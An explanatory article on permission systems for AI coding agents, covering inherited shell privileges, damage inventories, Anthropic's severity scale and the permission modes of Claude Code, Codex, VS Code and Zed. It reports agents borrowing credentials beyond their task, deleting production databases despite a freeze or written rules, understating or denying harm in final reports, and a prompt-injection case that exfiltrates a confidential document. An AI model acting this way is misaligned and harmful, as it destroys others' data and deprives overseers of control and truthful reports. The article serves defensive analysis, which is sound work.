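# Permission systems for AI coding agents: automatic approval and per-command confirmation of shell commands

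## How a coding agent runs commands with the user's privileges

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that works on software by repeatedly proposing an action and receiving the result. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent searches the project, edits files and runs shell commands, which the developer would otherwise type into a terminal. These commands run on the developer's machine, usually with the developer's full privileges. A permission system determines which commands run immediately, which need a person's approval, which a second model reviews and which never run. The importance of this system depends on what a command can do, which in turn depends on how the agent starts it.

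### From the request to a shell process and back

The model only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, supplies file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together, by Anthropic's definition. The model requests an action through a tool call, a structured message that names one thing for the harness to do, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for programmers who build their own harness, has the model name the command and makes the programmer's application responsible for the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks.

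Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through the agent loop. The harness sends the model the request together with standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with a shell tool call containing the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness starts a process to run the command, collects the output, which shows three failures, and adds it to the conversation. The model then requests the contents of `auth.ts` and the matching test file. Next it requests an edit to `auth.ts` and a second run of `npm test`, in which all three tests pass. The model's fourth reply contains only text, and the loop ends because the reply has no tool call.

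*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI, where a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model writes every command that follows from the request.

The permission check belongs after the model's reply arrives and before the shell process starts. If the check refuses a command, the model receives a rejection message instead of the command's output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore stops only that command, and the model can still propose another with the same aim.

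Instructions to the model are separate from this check. Bolin shows that Codex adds a message to each conversation describing which files and network connections commands can access and when the model should ask the user for permission. This message influences what the model proposes, but only the harness or the operating system can stop a proposed command from running or opening a file.

### What the shell process inherits

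Linux treats a command that a model proposed the same way as one that a person typed. Each process has numeric IDs for a user and one or more groups, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses them to determine which files the process may open. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs. *environ(7)* describes the same inheritance for the environment, a list of named values that programs consult for settings and, often, for passwords and access tokens. When the developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `npm test`, each process inherits the developer's user and group IDs.

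The test process can therefore read and change whatever the developer can in the home directory, including other projects. It can read the private SSH keys with which the developer logs in to servers and uploads code. A passphrase protects a key file, but many developers run a background program that holds the unlocked key, and other processes under the same account can use that key. Command-line tools for cloud services commonly keep their logins in the home directory or take them from environment variables, so the process can also reach the developer's cloud account. It can use the network, including any internal company systems that the machine can contact. Because it runs under the developer's user ID, it can also send signals that shut down the developer's other programs. Commands run in a terminal normally have all of this access, so none of it requires a security flaw.

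Claude Code also carries over some of the developer's shell setup. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the harness runs the user's shell startup file when a session begins, then applies the file's aliases and functions to every command. Because an alias changes what a command name means, the same text can do different things on two developers' machines. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so a variable set in one command is gone by the next. Running a command in a new process does not reduce its privileges, because the process inherits them from the harness. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

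### Why a shell is a wider grant than an edit tool

Claude Code's edit tool takes a file, the text to replace and its replacement. The text to replace must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model sets the tool to change every occurrence. The harness can therefore show the user the file and the full change before making the edit. It also saves a copy of the file first, so the user can undo the edit.

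A shell tool has no comparable limits. In the definition that Bolin reproduces from Codex, the model can supply any command, along with a working directory and a time limit. The text of a command also doesn't determine what it will do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file assigns to it, and that script loads test files that can contain any code. In Anthropic's example, the model edited `auth.ts` between two runs of `npm test`, so the same command executed different code the second time.

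Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLOWSH* that one shell call can launch other programs and perform many file and network operations, and that its effects depend so much on the circumstances in which it runs that nobody can reliably predict them from the command. *FLOWSH* proposes watching commands as they execute instead.

An edit is a narrower action than a shell command only until something runs the edited file, which happens within seconds when the agent is fixing tests. The lasting difference is in what the user can undo. Claude Code can restore an edited file from its saved copy, but a shell command can act directly on remote systems such as databases and deployments, and Anthropic notes that no saved copy exists for those actions.

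### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to well-meaning programs as much as to hostile ones.

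Fixing the failing test requires access to the project directory and the programs that run the tests, and perhaps a connection to a local test server. It does not require the SSH keys or the cloud login, and granting access to them means much more can go wrong. But nobody knows in advance exactly which privileges the task will need. After the first test run, the agent may discover that a software package is missing, and downloading it requires network access that the original request gave no reason to grant. Giving the agent the developer's whole account avoids this problem but abandons the principle of least privilege.

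Saltzer and Schroeder also define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations and which it therefore holds accountable. On the developer's machine, the principal is the developer. If the agent uses the developer's key to delete a branch on a server, the server's log attributes the deletion to the developer.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a license to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let the debugging output replace the billing data. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own license, and in Hardy's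 analysis it had no way to specify which authority to use for each file.

A coding agent is open to a similar confusion, because it acts with the developer's authority on text that comes from many people. Suppose a failing test prints an error message written by a software package's maker, and the message includes an instruction to upload a configuration file to a certain address. If the model follows the instruction, the upload runs as the developer. The operating system checks only whether the developer may read the file and open the connection, and the developer may do both. In one respect the agent is worse off than the compiler. The compiler kept its own program separate from the file names that users gave it, but agents, as Michael and Roesner (2026) observe in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

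Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have held one token for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. It could not have opened a file by name alone. In a standard shell, by contrast, commands refer to files by name and act on them with all of the developer's permissions.

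### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The agent may exceed the user's request while trying to help. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. An agent could do the same when a test cannot log in to a service. The test may then pass, but using a token that belongs to different work falls outside the authorization scope, the set of objects and actions that the user's request permits the agent to touch. Anthropic considers this behavior tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

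An agent can also make an honest mistake, in which it stays with the task but misjudges how far an action's effects extend. For example, if the test needs an empty database, the agent might clear one that the whole team is using, mistaking it for a disposable copy.

In prompt injection, an outside party plants text in a file, web page or tool result to steer the agent away from the user's task. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which a user asks an agent to compare published research with a confidential project. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install and run a particular package to make the comparison. The attacker wrote the package, which sends the user's design document to the attacker's server.

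Lastly, a misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own. For example, it might loosen the agent's permission settings while repairing the test, so that later commands run without review. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this kind of misalignment in practice, but that statement does not cover models released since. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six define no threat model, and most of the others are designed for a benign but fallible agent. Their classification of adversaries does not include an agent with its own aims.

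Anthropic's defense in all four cases is to block the action. This makes sense because a deleted database is gone whatever the cause. But the action has to be recognized before it can be blocked, and how hard that is depends on the cause. Comparing a command with the user's request can expose the borrowed token. The same check misses the shared database because clearing a test database fits the request, and only someone who knows what the database is for would object. In the case of the planted instruction, the user sees what looks like an ordinary package installation.

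### Who approves a command, and what it can reach

A permission system therefore has to determine both who approves a command and what the command can reach once it runs. The approver can be the user, a stored rule, a reviewing model or nobody. The command might have access to the developer's whole account, or to little more than the project directory if it runs inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses it can reach. These decisions are separate. Approving `npm test`, even after reading it carefully, doesn't reduce what the test process can reach, and a command confined to the project directory can still destroy the project.

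Anthropic's *Bash tool* guide includes a sample safety check that allows nine commands, most of them for reading or searching files, and tries to reject the symbols that join commands together. Anthropic calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary", because it misses some forms of those symbols. For actual enforcement, Anthropic recommends running the whole session in a container or virtual machine. The check also allows `cat`, which prints a file, without restricting which file, so an agent running under the developer's account could print a private key.

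Confining the agent also has problems, which Kim and colleagues illustrate by applying different defenses to their planted-instruction case. A user who confirms every command approves the malicious package, because the prompt gives no sign that the confidential document will leave the machine. A permissive sandbox allows the theft without asking the user, and a strict one blocks both the theft and the comparison the user wanted. This is a constructed scenario, not a measurement, but the difficulty is general. An approver has to judge a command before seeing its effects, and whoever sets a sandbox's limits has to do so before knowing what the task will require.

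A product can change who approves a command without changing the privileges the command runs with. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a reviewing model checks most actions in place of the user. If that model approves `npm test`, the command still runs under the developer's account, with the developer's keys, unless someone has also set up a sandbox.

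## Working out what an agent session could damage

A developer's request is a poor guide to what the session could damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate from its effective authority. The mandate is roughly what the agent is authorized to do, judged from the user's request, the ticket and the organization's policies. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network connections, except what an enforced control reliably blocks. Adding a phone number field to a customer table is a narrow mandate. But if the session can open the production database with an administrator's password, its effective authority includes deleting every customer record, even when a written instruction says to leave production alone.

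Most of the recorded harm came from agents doing ordinary work. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) catalogued 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, 67 of them involving coding agents. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The leading causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a high-impact step that a human process would have held for confirmation (21). The catalogue covers only publicly reported incidents, so the counts partly reflect what people find worth reporting. In tests, *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks, but its scenarios were designed to provoke such actions, so the rate for everyday work may be lower.

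### Listing what the session can reach

The best place to draw up the list is the terminal that will start the harness, since the agent's commands inherit that terminal's account and environment. The developer should run the checks by hand, because if the agent runs them, any password a command prints becomes part of the conversation with the model.

The assessment starts with files outside the project, including the developer's other projects, personal documents, external drives and folders that a sync service mirrors to other machines. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports one such loss from August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports another from the same month, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

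The developer next looks for stored credentials, including SSH keys, the saved logins of command-line tools, and any secrets in environment variables or environment files (text files, often called `.env`, from which a program loads its settings). For each credential, the developer checks with the issuing service what the holder may do, because a token can grant far more access than its name suggests. In May 2026 an attacker compromised a single GitHub employee's computer through a malicious editor extension and used it to clone about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, according to Sophos. An agent on that computer could have had much the same access.

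The developer finds production systems, the ones customers use, by tracing every credential, server address and deployment setting to the machine it connects to. A label such as "test" or "staging" (a rehearsal copy of production) is weak evidence that production is out of reach, since the credentials used there may also give access to production.

Shared infrastructure includes the team's remote git repository, build servers, compute clusters and common test databases. An agent using these systems can easily pick something that belongs to a colleague. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a compute cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

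Public destinations are easy to overlook because nothing on the machine breaks when an agent uses them. A login that can push code to a private repository can often create a public one too, and the same machine may have credentials for publishing software packages. The incidents Wang and colleagues list include coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. In another of Anthropic's adapted cases, an agent prepares to post a script to GitHub's code-sharing service to get help with debugging.

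### Whether the damage can be undone, and who bears it

For each item on the list, the developer works out how to reverse the worst effect and who else would suffer in the meantime.

A backup helps only if the session cannot destroy it too. Local git history does not meet this condition because it is stored in a folder inside the project. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that in September 2026 a cleanup script written by Claude Code deleted 48,218 files of a Windows project in 103 seconds and damaged the local git data. The script had failed to recognize certain links between folders. A copy on a remote server would have survived, provided the script could not reach that server.

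The backup also has to contain the data. Apple's iCloud can replace a local file with an empty placeholder and keep the contents online. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an agent copied such placeholders and then deleted the originals. They gave the task to OpenAI's Codex and to Claude Code, both running without approval prompts, and each repeated the deletion in all three of its sessions. Partial recovery is common enough to plan for. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups restored only some of the data.

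Nobody can fully undo a disclosure. Revoking a leaked password stops later use of it, but data that someone has already copied stays copied.

An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it damaged. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. After an accident, the developer should check the files, the database and the provider's console directly.

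Who bears the loss matters. A developer can reasonably risk a day of their own work, but colleagues who lose branches and customers who lose records had no say in the permission settings.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out a scale of harm from 0 to 10 that takes in both reversibility and the number of people affected. It fixes three points:

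- 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

Grades in between are a matter of judgment. A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, which separates a deletion the user ordered from one the agent chose.

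Anthropic had a model apply both scales to Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of grade 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which a reviewing model approved actions. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

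An inventory has to grade what an agent could do, while the scale grades only what it did. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had turned off per-command confirmation on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the deletions belong near the bottom of the scale. But nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from a critical one, so on a different task it could have led to an action graded 7.

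### One developer's inventory

Suppose a developer at a small company asks an agent to add a phone number field to the customer table. The project is a git repository with a private remote copy that four colleagues also use. The developer has logged in to the company's cloud account as an administrator. The project's `.env` file holds the address and password of the production database, and the cloud provider backs up that database every night.

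The developer first lists the names of the environment variables and the files in the home directory, then checks which remote repositories are configured in git and whether the login can delete branches there. The cloud provider's console shows the role attached to the login. The address in `.env` identifies the database, and querying the database shows the permissions of the account that uses the password, which in this example include deleting tables. The grades below apply Anthropic's fixed points to each worst case.

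| Within reach | Worst effect | Way back | Who else bears it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted work in the project | The agent deletes it | None for changes made through the shell | Nobody | 2 |
| The `.env` file | The agent deletes it | Colleagues or the provider's console supply the values again | Nobody, or a colleague for an hour | 1 |
| Branches on the remote repository | The agent deletes or overwrites colleagues' branches | Colleagues' own copies, if recent | Four colleagues | 4 to 5 |
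| The production database, through the password | The agent deletes tables | Last night's backup, without today's changes | Customers and the company | 7 |
| The cloud account | The agent deletes the database together with its backups | Perhaps the provider's support staff | Customers and the company | 8 to 9 |
| A new public repository | The agent publishes the source code or customer data | None | Customers and the company | 8 to 10 |

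The `.env` row is worth listing because teams usually keep such files out of git, as they contain passwords, so git cannot restore them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same tidy-up request, and three destroyed an old environment file called `.env.old`.

The nightly backup keeps the database row at 7 only if the agent uses just the database password. The session also has the cloud account login, which can delete the backup, so the session as a whole reaches 8 or 9.

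The password is still the more likely source of trouble, because the task leads the agent directly to it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a request for one new field that ended with 87 deleted tables, because the environment file pointed at production and the database tool did not check. Madden, who leads a team at Prisma, which makes such tools, argues that the tools are mostly to blame. Their warnings often name the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. But he concedes that no tool can stop a process that has the password from connecting directly. The developer's simplest improvement is therefore to put the address and password of a local test database in `.env`, and then to log out of the cloud account, which this task does not need.

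### Anthropic's internal incident log

Anthropic's incident log for its own agents includes three actions that correspond closely to the table. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking initiative that the user did not intend. It has not published which approvals were in force or the eventual losses, so any grade is approximate.

In the first, an agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction. In Anthropic's adapted version, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern to match the old ones and runs the delete command, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The damage rates about a 4 if colleagues still have copies, and higher if the branches held the only copy of someone's work. Asking "local or remote?" would have prevented the deletion, as would a login without permission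 to delete other people's branches.

Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. The token stayed inside the company, and the engineer could revoke it, which suggests a 3 or 4. While the token remained valid, anyone able to read it on the cluster could have acted on GitHub as that engineer, so the damage depends on who had access and what the token allowed. A short-lived token for a single repository would have limited how long someone could misuse it and which repositories they could reach.

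In the remaining entry, an agent tried to run migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) against production. An attempt that changes nothing causes little harm, but if the migrations had run and removed data, the result would have matched Anthropic's example of a 7. The agent could not have made the attempt without production credentials in the session.

### Three deleted production databases

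News reports of agent accidents can be inaccurate. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source available and corrected 76 of them. Two more conflicted with their sources. One was a headline attributing the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause. In each of the following cases, the person or company involved has confirmed the deletion.

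In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the software platform Replit's coding agent. He had spent nine days directing it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and had then declared a freeze on changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The approval step was an instruction to the model to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes (The Stack), and Replit recovered the data.

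The case matches Anthropic's example of a 7 almost exactly. A separate development database would probably have prevented it. Wang and colleagues tested this with two versions of a project, one whose automated tests used the production database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the separate one. The mechanism is a reconstruction, since Replit's internal logs are not public, but the comparison isolates the effect of sharing the database. Wang and colleagues also ran the shared version in Codex and Claude Code with approval prompts off. The models asked for permission because of the freeze and no data was lost, but there were only six sessions, which is too few to rely on.

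The second deletion happened on February 26, 2026, while an engineer was watching. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, his course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

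Fortune (2026) traces the loss to this mistake in setting up the new laptop, but Grigorev describes a later step that mattered as much. He copied over an archive containing the old state file so that the agent could compare resources, and did not notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue, and Terraform's own confirmation was off. The command removed the production database, its automatic snapshots and the servers and network around it. Two and a half years of students' homework and projects were gone until Amazon restored them 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console.

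That is an 8, because the command also deleted the visible backups, and recovery depended on a copy Grigorev did not know existed. A separate setup for the new site, deletion protection on the database, or a careful look at the list of resources Terraform planned to destroy would have protected the course platform. Grigorev now reviews each plan and runs every Terraform command himself.

In April 2026, an agent working on another task deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment, according to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*. It found an access token for the hosting company Railway on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production data. Railway's API carried out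 the deletion immediately. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked.

The outage lasted 30 hours, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the backups were gone too. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. This incident also rates an 8 because one call took down the whole business and the customer could not reverse it without the host's help.

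The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also issued tokens limited to a single project and environment, and one for staging could not have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab admits that the process of creating a token did not make this choice obvious. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by programs had no such window. Railway has since extended the delay to them.

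## Choosing a permission mode

An inventory shows what a session could damage, and the permission mode determines which potentially damaging actions the agent can take without prior review. Each of the main coding tools offers modes ranging from prompting for almost every command to prompting for almost none, but their names can mislead. For example, Claude Code's "don't ask" mode is one of its strictest, and Codex with its approval policy set to `never` may be limited to reading files.

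### What runs without asking

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains the two settings that Codex combines instead. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three permission levels and a separate Autopilot mode for its code editor, VS Code. Zed, another code editor with a built-in agent, has a default answer that users can change for each tool, according to its *Tool Permissions*. The table shows how each behaves before the user adds any rules. The Zed entries date from March 2026 and the others from the autumn.

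| Tool and setting | Runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | File reads in the project, built-in list of read-only commands | Prompts the user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project | Prompts the user |
| Claude Code, plan | File reads, plus shell commands that the reviewing model approves | Blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
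| Claude Code, auto | File reads, edits in the project, and whatever else the reviewing model approves | Blocks the action; the agent may try another way |
| Claude Code, don't ask | The same as manual | Refuses without prompting |
| Claude Code, bypass | Nearly everything | Prompts before deleting the home directory and similar locations |
| Codex, `read-only` and `on-request` | File reads | Prompts the user |
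| Codex, `workspace-write` and `untrusted` | File reads, edits in the project, known safe read commands | Prompts the user |
| Codex, `workspace-write` and `on-request` | Edits and commands that stay in the project and off the network | Prompts the user |
| Codex, `workspace-write` and `never` | The same | The action fails |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nothing remains |
| VS Code, Manual | Common read-only commands | Prompts the user |
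| VS Code, Assisted | Calls that a reviewing model approves | Prompts the user |
| VS Code, Allow all or Autopilot | All tool calls | Nothing remains |
| Zed, `confirm` | Nothing that needs permission | Prompts the user |
| Zed, `allow` | Nearly everything | Blocks deletion of the home directory and similar locations |
| Zed, `deny` | Nothing that needs permission | Blocks the action |

Besides edits, Claude Code's accept-edits mode automatically approves some file commands inside the project, including `rm`, which deletes files. Claude Code's saved copies do not cover these deletions, so a developer should commit any work in progress before switching to this mode.

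In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a proposal before it changes any source files. It can still run shell commands while it investigates, and by default the reviewing model, not the user, approves them. These commands can change files, so plan mode does not guarantee that the project stays untouched. Plan mode also does not block edits in a terminal session that the developer started with bypass mode available. Anthropic notes that the model is still told not to edit in such a session, but any edit it attempts goes through.

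Users seem to give plans more attention than individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts. They probably reject many of those plans because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger. Even so, a plan shows the user the whole approach while it is still easy to change.

VS Code's Assisted level resembles Claude Code's auto mode, except that the user decides whenever the reviewing model does not approve. Autopilot approves every tool call, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise block its work. VS Code can also run an agent in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the repository in its own folder. Microsoft states that these sessions always use Allow all. A worktree keeps the agent's changes apart from the developer's but does not protect the rest of the machine. An enabled sandbox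 limits terminal commands at every permission level.

Zed's permission prompt includes an option to always allow a tool. Choosing it for the terminal tool sets the default for all shell commands to `allow` with a single click. Zed has built-in blocks only for recursive deletion of a few critical directories, so a command that publishes code or changes a remote server would then run without a prompt unless the user had written a rule against it.

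### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes what a command can access, which the sandbox setting controls, from when Codex has to stop for approval. With `read-only`, the agent can inspect files. With `workspace-write`, it can also edit files and run commands within the project, by default without network access. `danger-full-access` removes these limits.

The approval policy controls when Codex prompts the user. Under `untrusted`, Codex prompts before any command outside a small trusted set. Under `on-request`, it runs commands inside the sandbox and prompts when one needs access beyond what the sandbox allows. Under `never`, it doesn't prompt.

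Because the approval and sandbox settings are independent, the risk of `never` depends on the sandbox. In a read-only sandbox, the agent can only read. With `workspace-write`, it can edit the project and run the tests, but attempts to reach the network or write elsewhere fail. With `danger-full-access`, it has the same access as the developer's account, equivalent to Claude Code's bypass mode. A developer tired of prompts can therefore turn them off and keep the sandbox's limits. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but choosing a permission mode does not turn it on.

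On launch, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for a folder under version control and `read-only` for any other folder. Another setting, off by default, sends approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without this review.

### Three commands through Claude Code's decision order

Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks a tool call for developers who build their own programs on it:

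1. Hooks, which are scripts that the developer has set to run before tool calls, can refuse the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule forces a prompt.
4. The permission mode approves the call or passes it on.
5. A matching allow rule approves it, and so does the built-in list of calls that need no approval.
6. The developer's own program decides. In a terminal session, the user answers a prompt instead.

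Auto mode changes the order slightly. The harness applies the deny, ask and allow rules first, then approves file reads and edits in the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model.

Suppose an agent is finishing work on a branch for a developer who has not set up any hooks or permission rules. It tries to run the tests with `npm test`, install a package with `npm install`, and force-push the branch with `git push --force`. A force-push replaces the branch on the server with the local version and can erase commits that colleagues have added.

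In manual mode, no earlier step allows or blocks any of these commands, so the developer gets three prompts. A rule allowing `npm test` would remove the first. The other two commands would still need confirmation, although one adds a package to the developer's own project and the other could destroy colleagues' work.

In auto mode, the reviewing model checks all three. Anthropic's default list permits local file operations in the project, which suggests that the model will approve an ordinary test run, though the list doesn't mention tests. A rule that allows exactly `npm test` lets that command skip the review. While auto mode is on, the harness ignores broader rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let arbitrary code run unreviewed.

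The default list permits installing packages that the project already declares in its configuration or lock file. It doesn't cover a package that the agent has just picked, so the reviewing model has to judge whether installing it fits the request. The malicious package in Kim and colleagues' constructed attack was one the agent had just picked.

The default list blocks the force-push. The agent typically receives the name of the rule it broke and can try something else. The user can lift the block with a message that names the branch, but "you can force-push" is not specific enough. An ordinary push to the repository passes by default, even to the main branch, unless its content breaks another rule. A team that wants a person to check every push has to add an ask rule.

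Old allow rules can undermine auto mode because they apply before the reviewing model checks a command. If a developer allowed every `git push` command to avoid prompts in manual mode, force-pushes will also skip review in auto mode, which ignores some kinds of allow rule but not this one. Deleting the rule fixes this, as does adding a deny rule for force-pushes, because deny rules take priority over allow rules.

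In bypass mode, all three commands run at step 4. A deny rule would still have blocked the force-push at step 2, and an ask rule would have forced a prompt. Without either rule, the only remaining protection is a server-side ban on force-pushes to that branch, if the repository's administrators have set one. The harness still prompts before running a shell command that it recognizes as an attempt to delete a critical location such as the home directory, and in a terminal it refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Developers can turn off this prompt, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands.

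By default, Codex sorts the same commands by the access they need. It runs the tests in the sandbox without a prompt. The installation and the push need the network, so Codex prompts for both, as it would for an ordinary push. This is cruder than judging each command against the request, but it doesn't depend on a model understanding what the command does.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Claude Code sessions used to start in manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic made it available to all users on July 10, and on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in at first. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change.

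Claude Code 2.1.283 made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. It was out by September 28, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also make auto mode the default the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

Several kinds of session still start in manual mode:

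- Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, keep manual as the default.
- Scripted runs, which developers start with `claude -p` or through the Agent SDK, have started in manual mode since version 2.1.302 unless the developer sets another mode. The harness refuses calls that need approval unless a rule, hook or other program approves them.
- Sessions with older models that auto mode does not support, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, start in manual mode.
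- Auto mode is unavailable if a settings file disables it or Anthropic has temporarily turned it off.

Developers who had already chosen a different default keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. A repository's own settings file cannot start a terminal session in auto or bypass mode, but it can select accept edits mode or plan mode. The status bar is worth checking before the first request because it shows the current mode. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab in auto mode switches to manual.

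Anthropic's advice about isolation changed along with the default. At launch, the company recommended running auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its table of common setups listed auto mode as needing no isolation and described a sandbox or container as additional protection. Anthropic based the new default on tests in which auto mode did at least as well as human approval on every measure. But it says auto mode does not eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

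Auto mode also encourages the model to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, although the model still asks if the user's request calls for it. This reduces interruptions, but some questions are useful, and one might have prevented the deletion of remote branches recorded in Anthropic's incident log. Developers using auto mode should therefore specify details in the request, such as which branches to delete.

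In auto mode, the agent can also read files outside the project. The first time a file tool tries to read outside the working directories, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, the agent can open files elsewhere in the home directory without further prompts. It is safer to block these reads and add any other folder the task needs as a working directory.

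### How developers use the modes

Many developers had stopped approving each command before the default changed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

The 62% figure counts people who waived the prompt for one harmless command along with people who turned off all checks, so it is a poor measure of how many gave up on manual approval. The 25% figure is more useful, but it does not show how many of those sessions ran in containers, where bypass mode belongs. Anthropic published both figures to argue for auto mode. Still, a quarter of sessions is a lot for a mode whose documentation restricts it to isolated environments.

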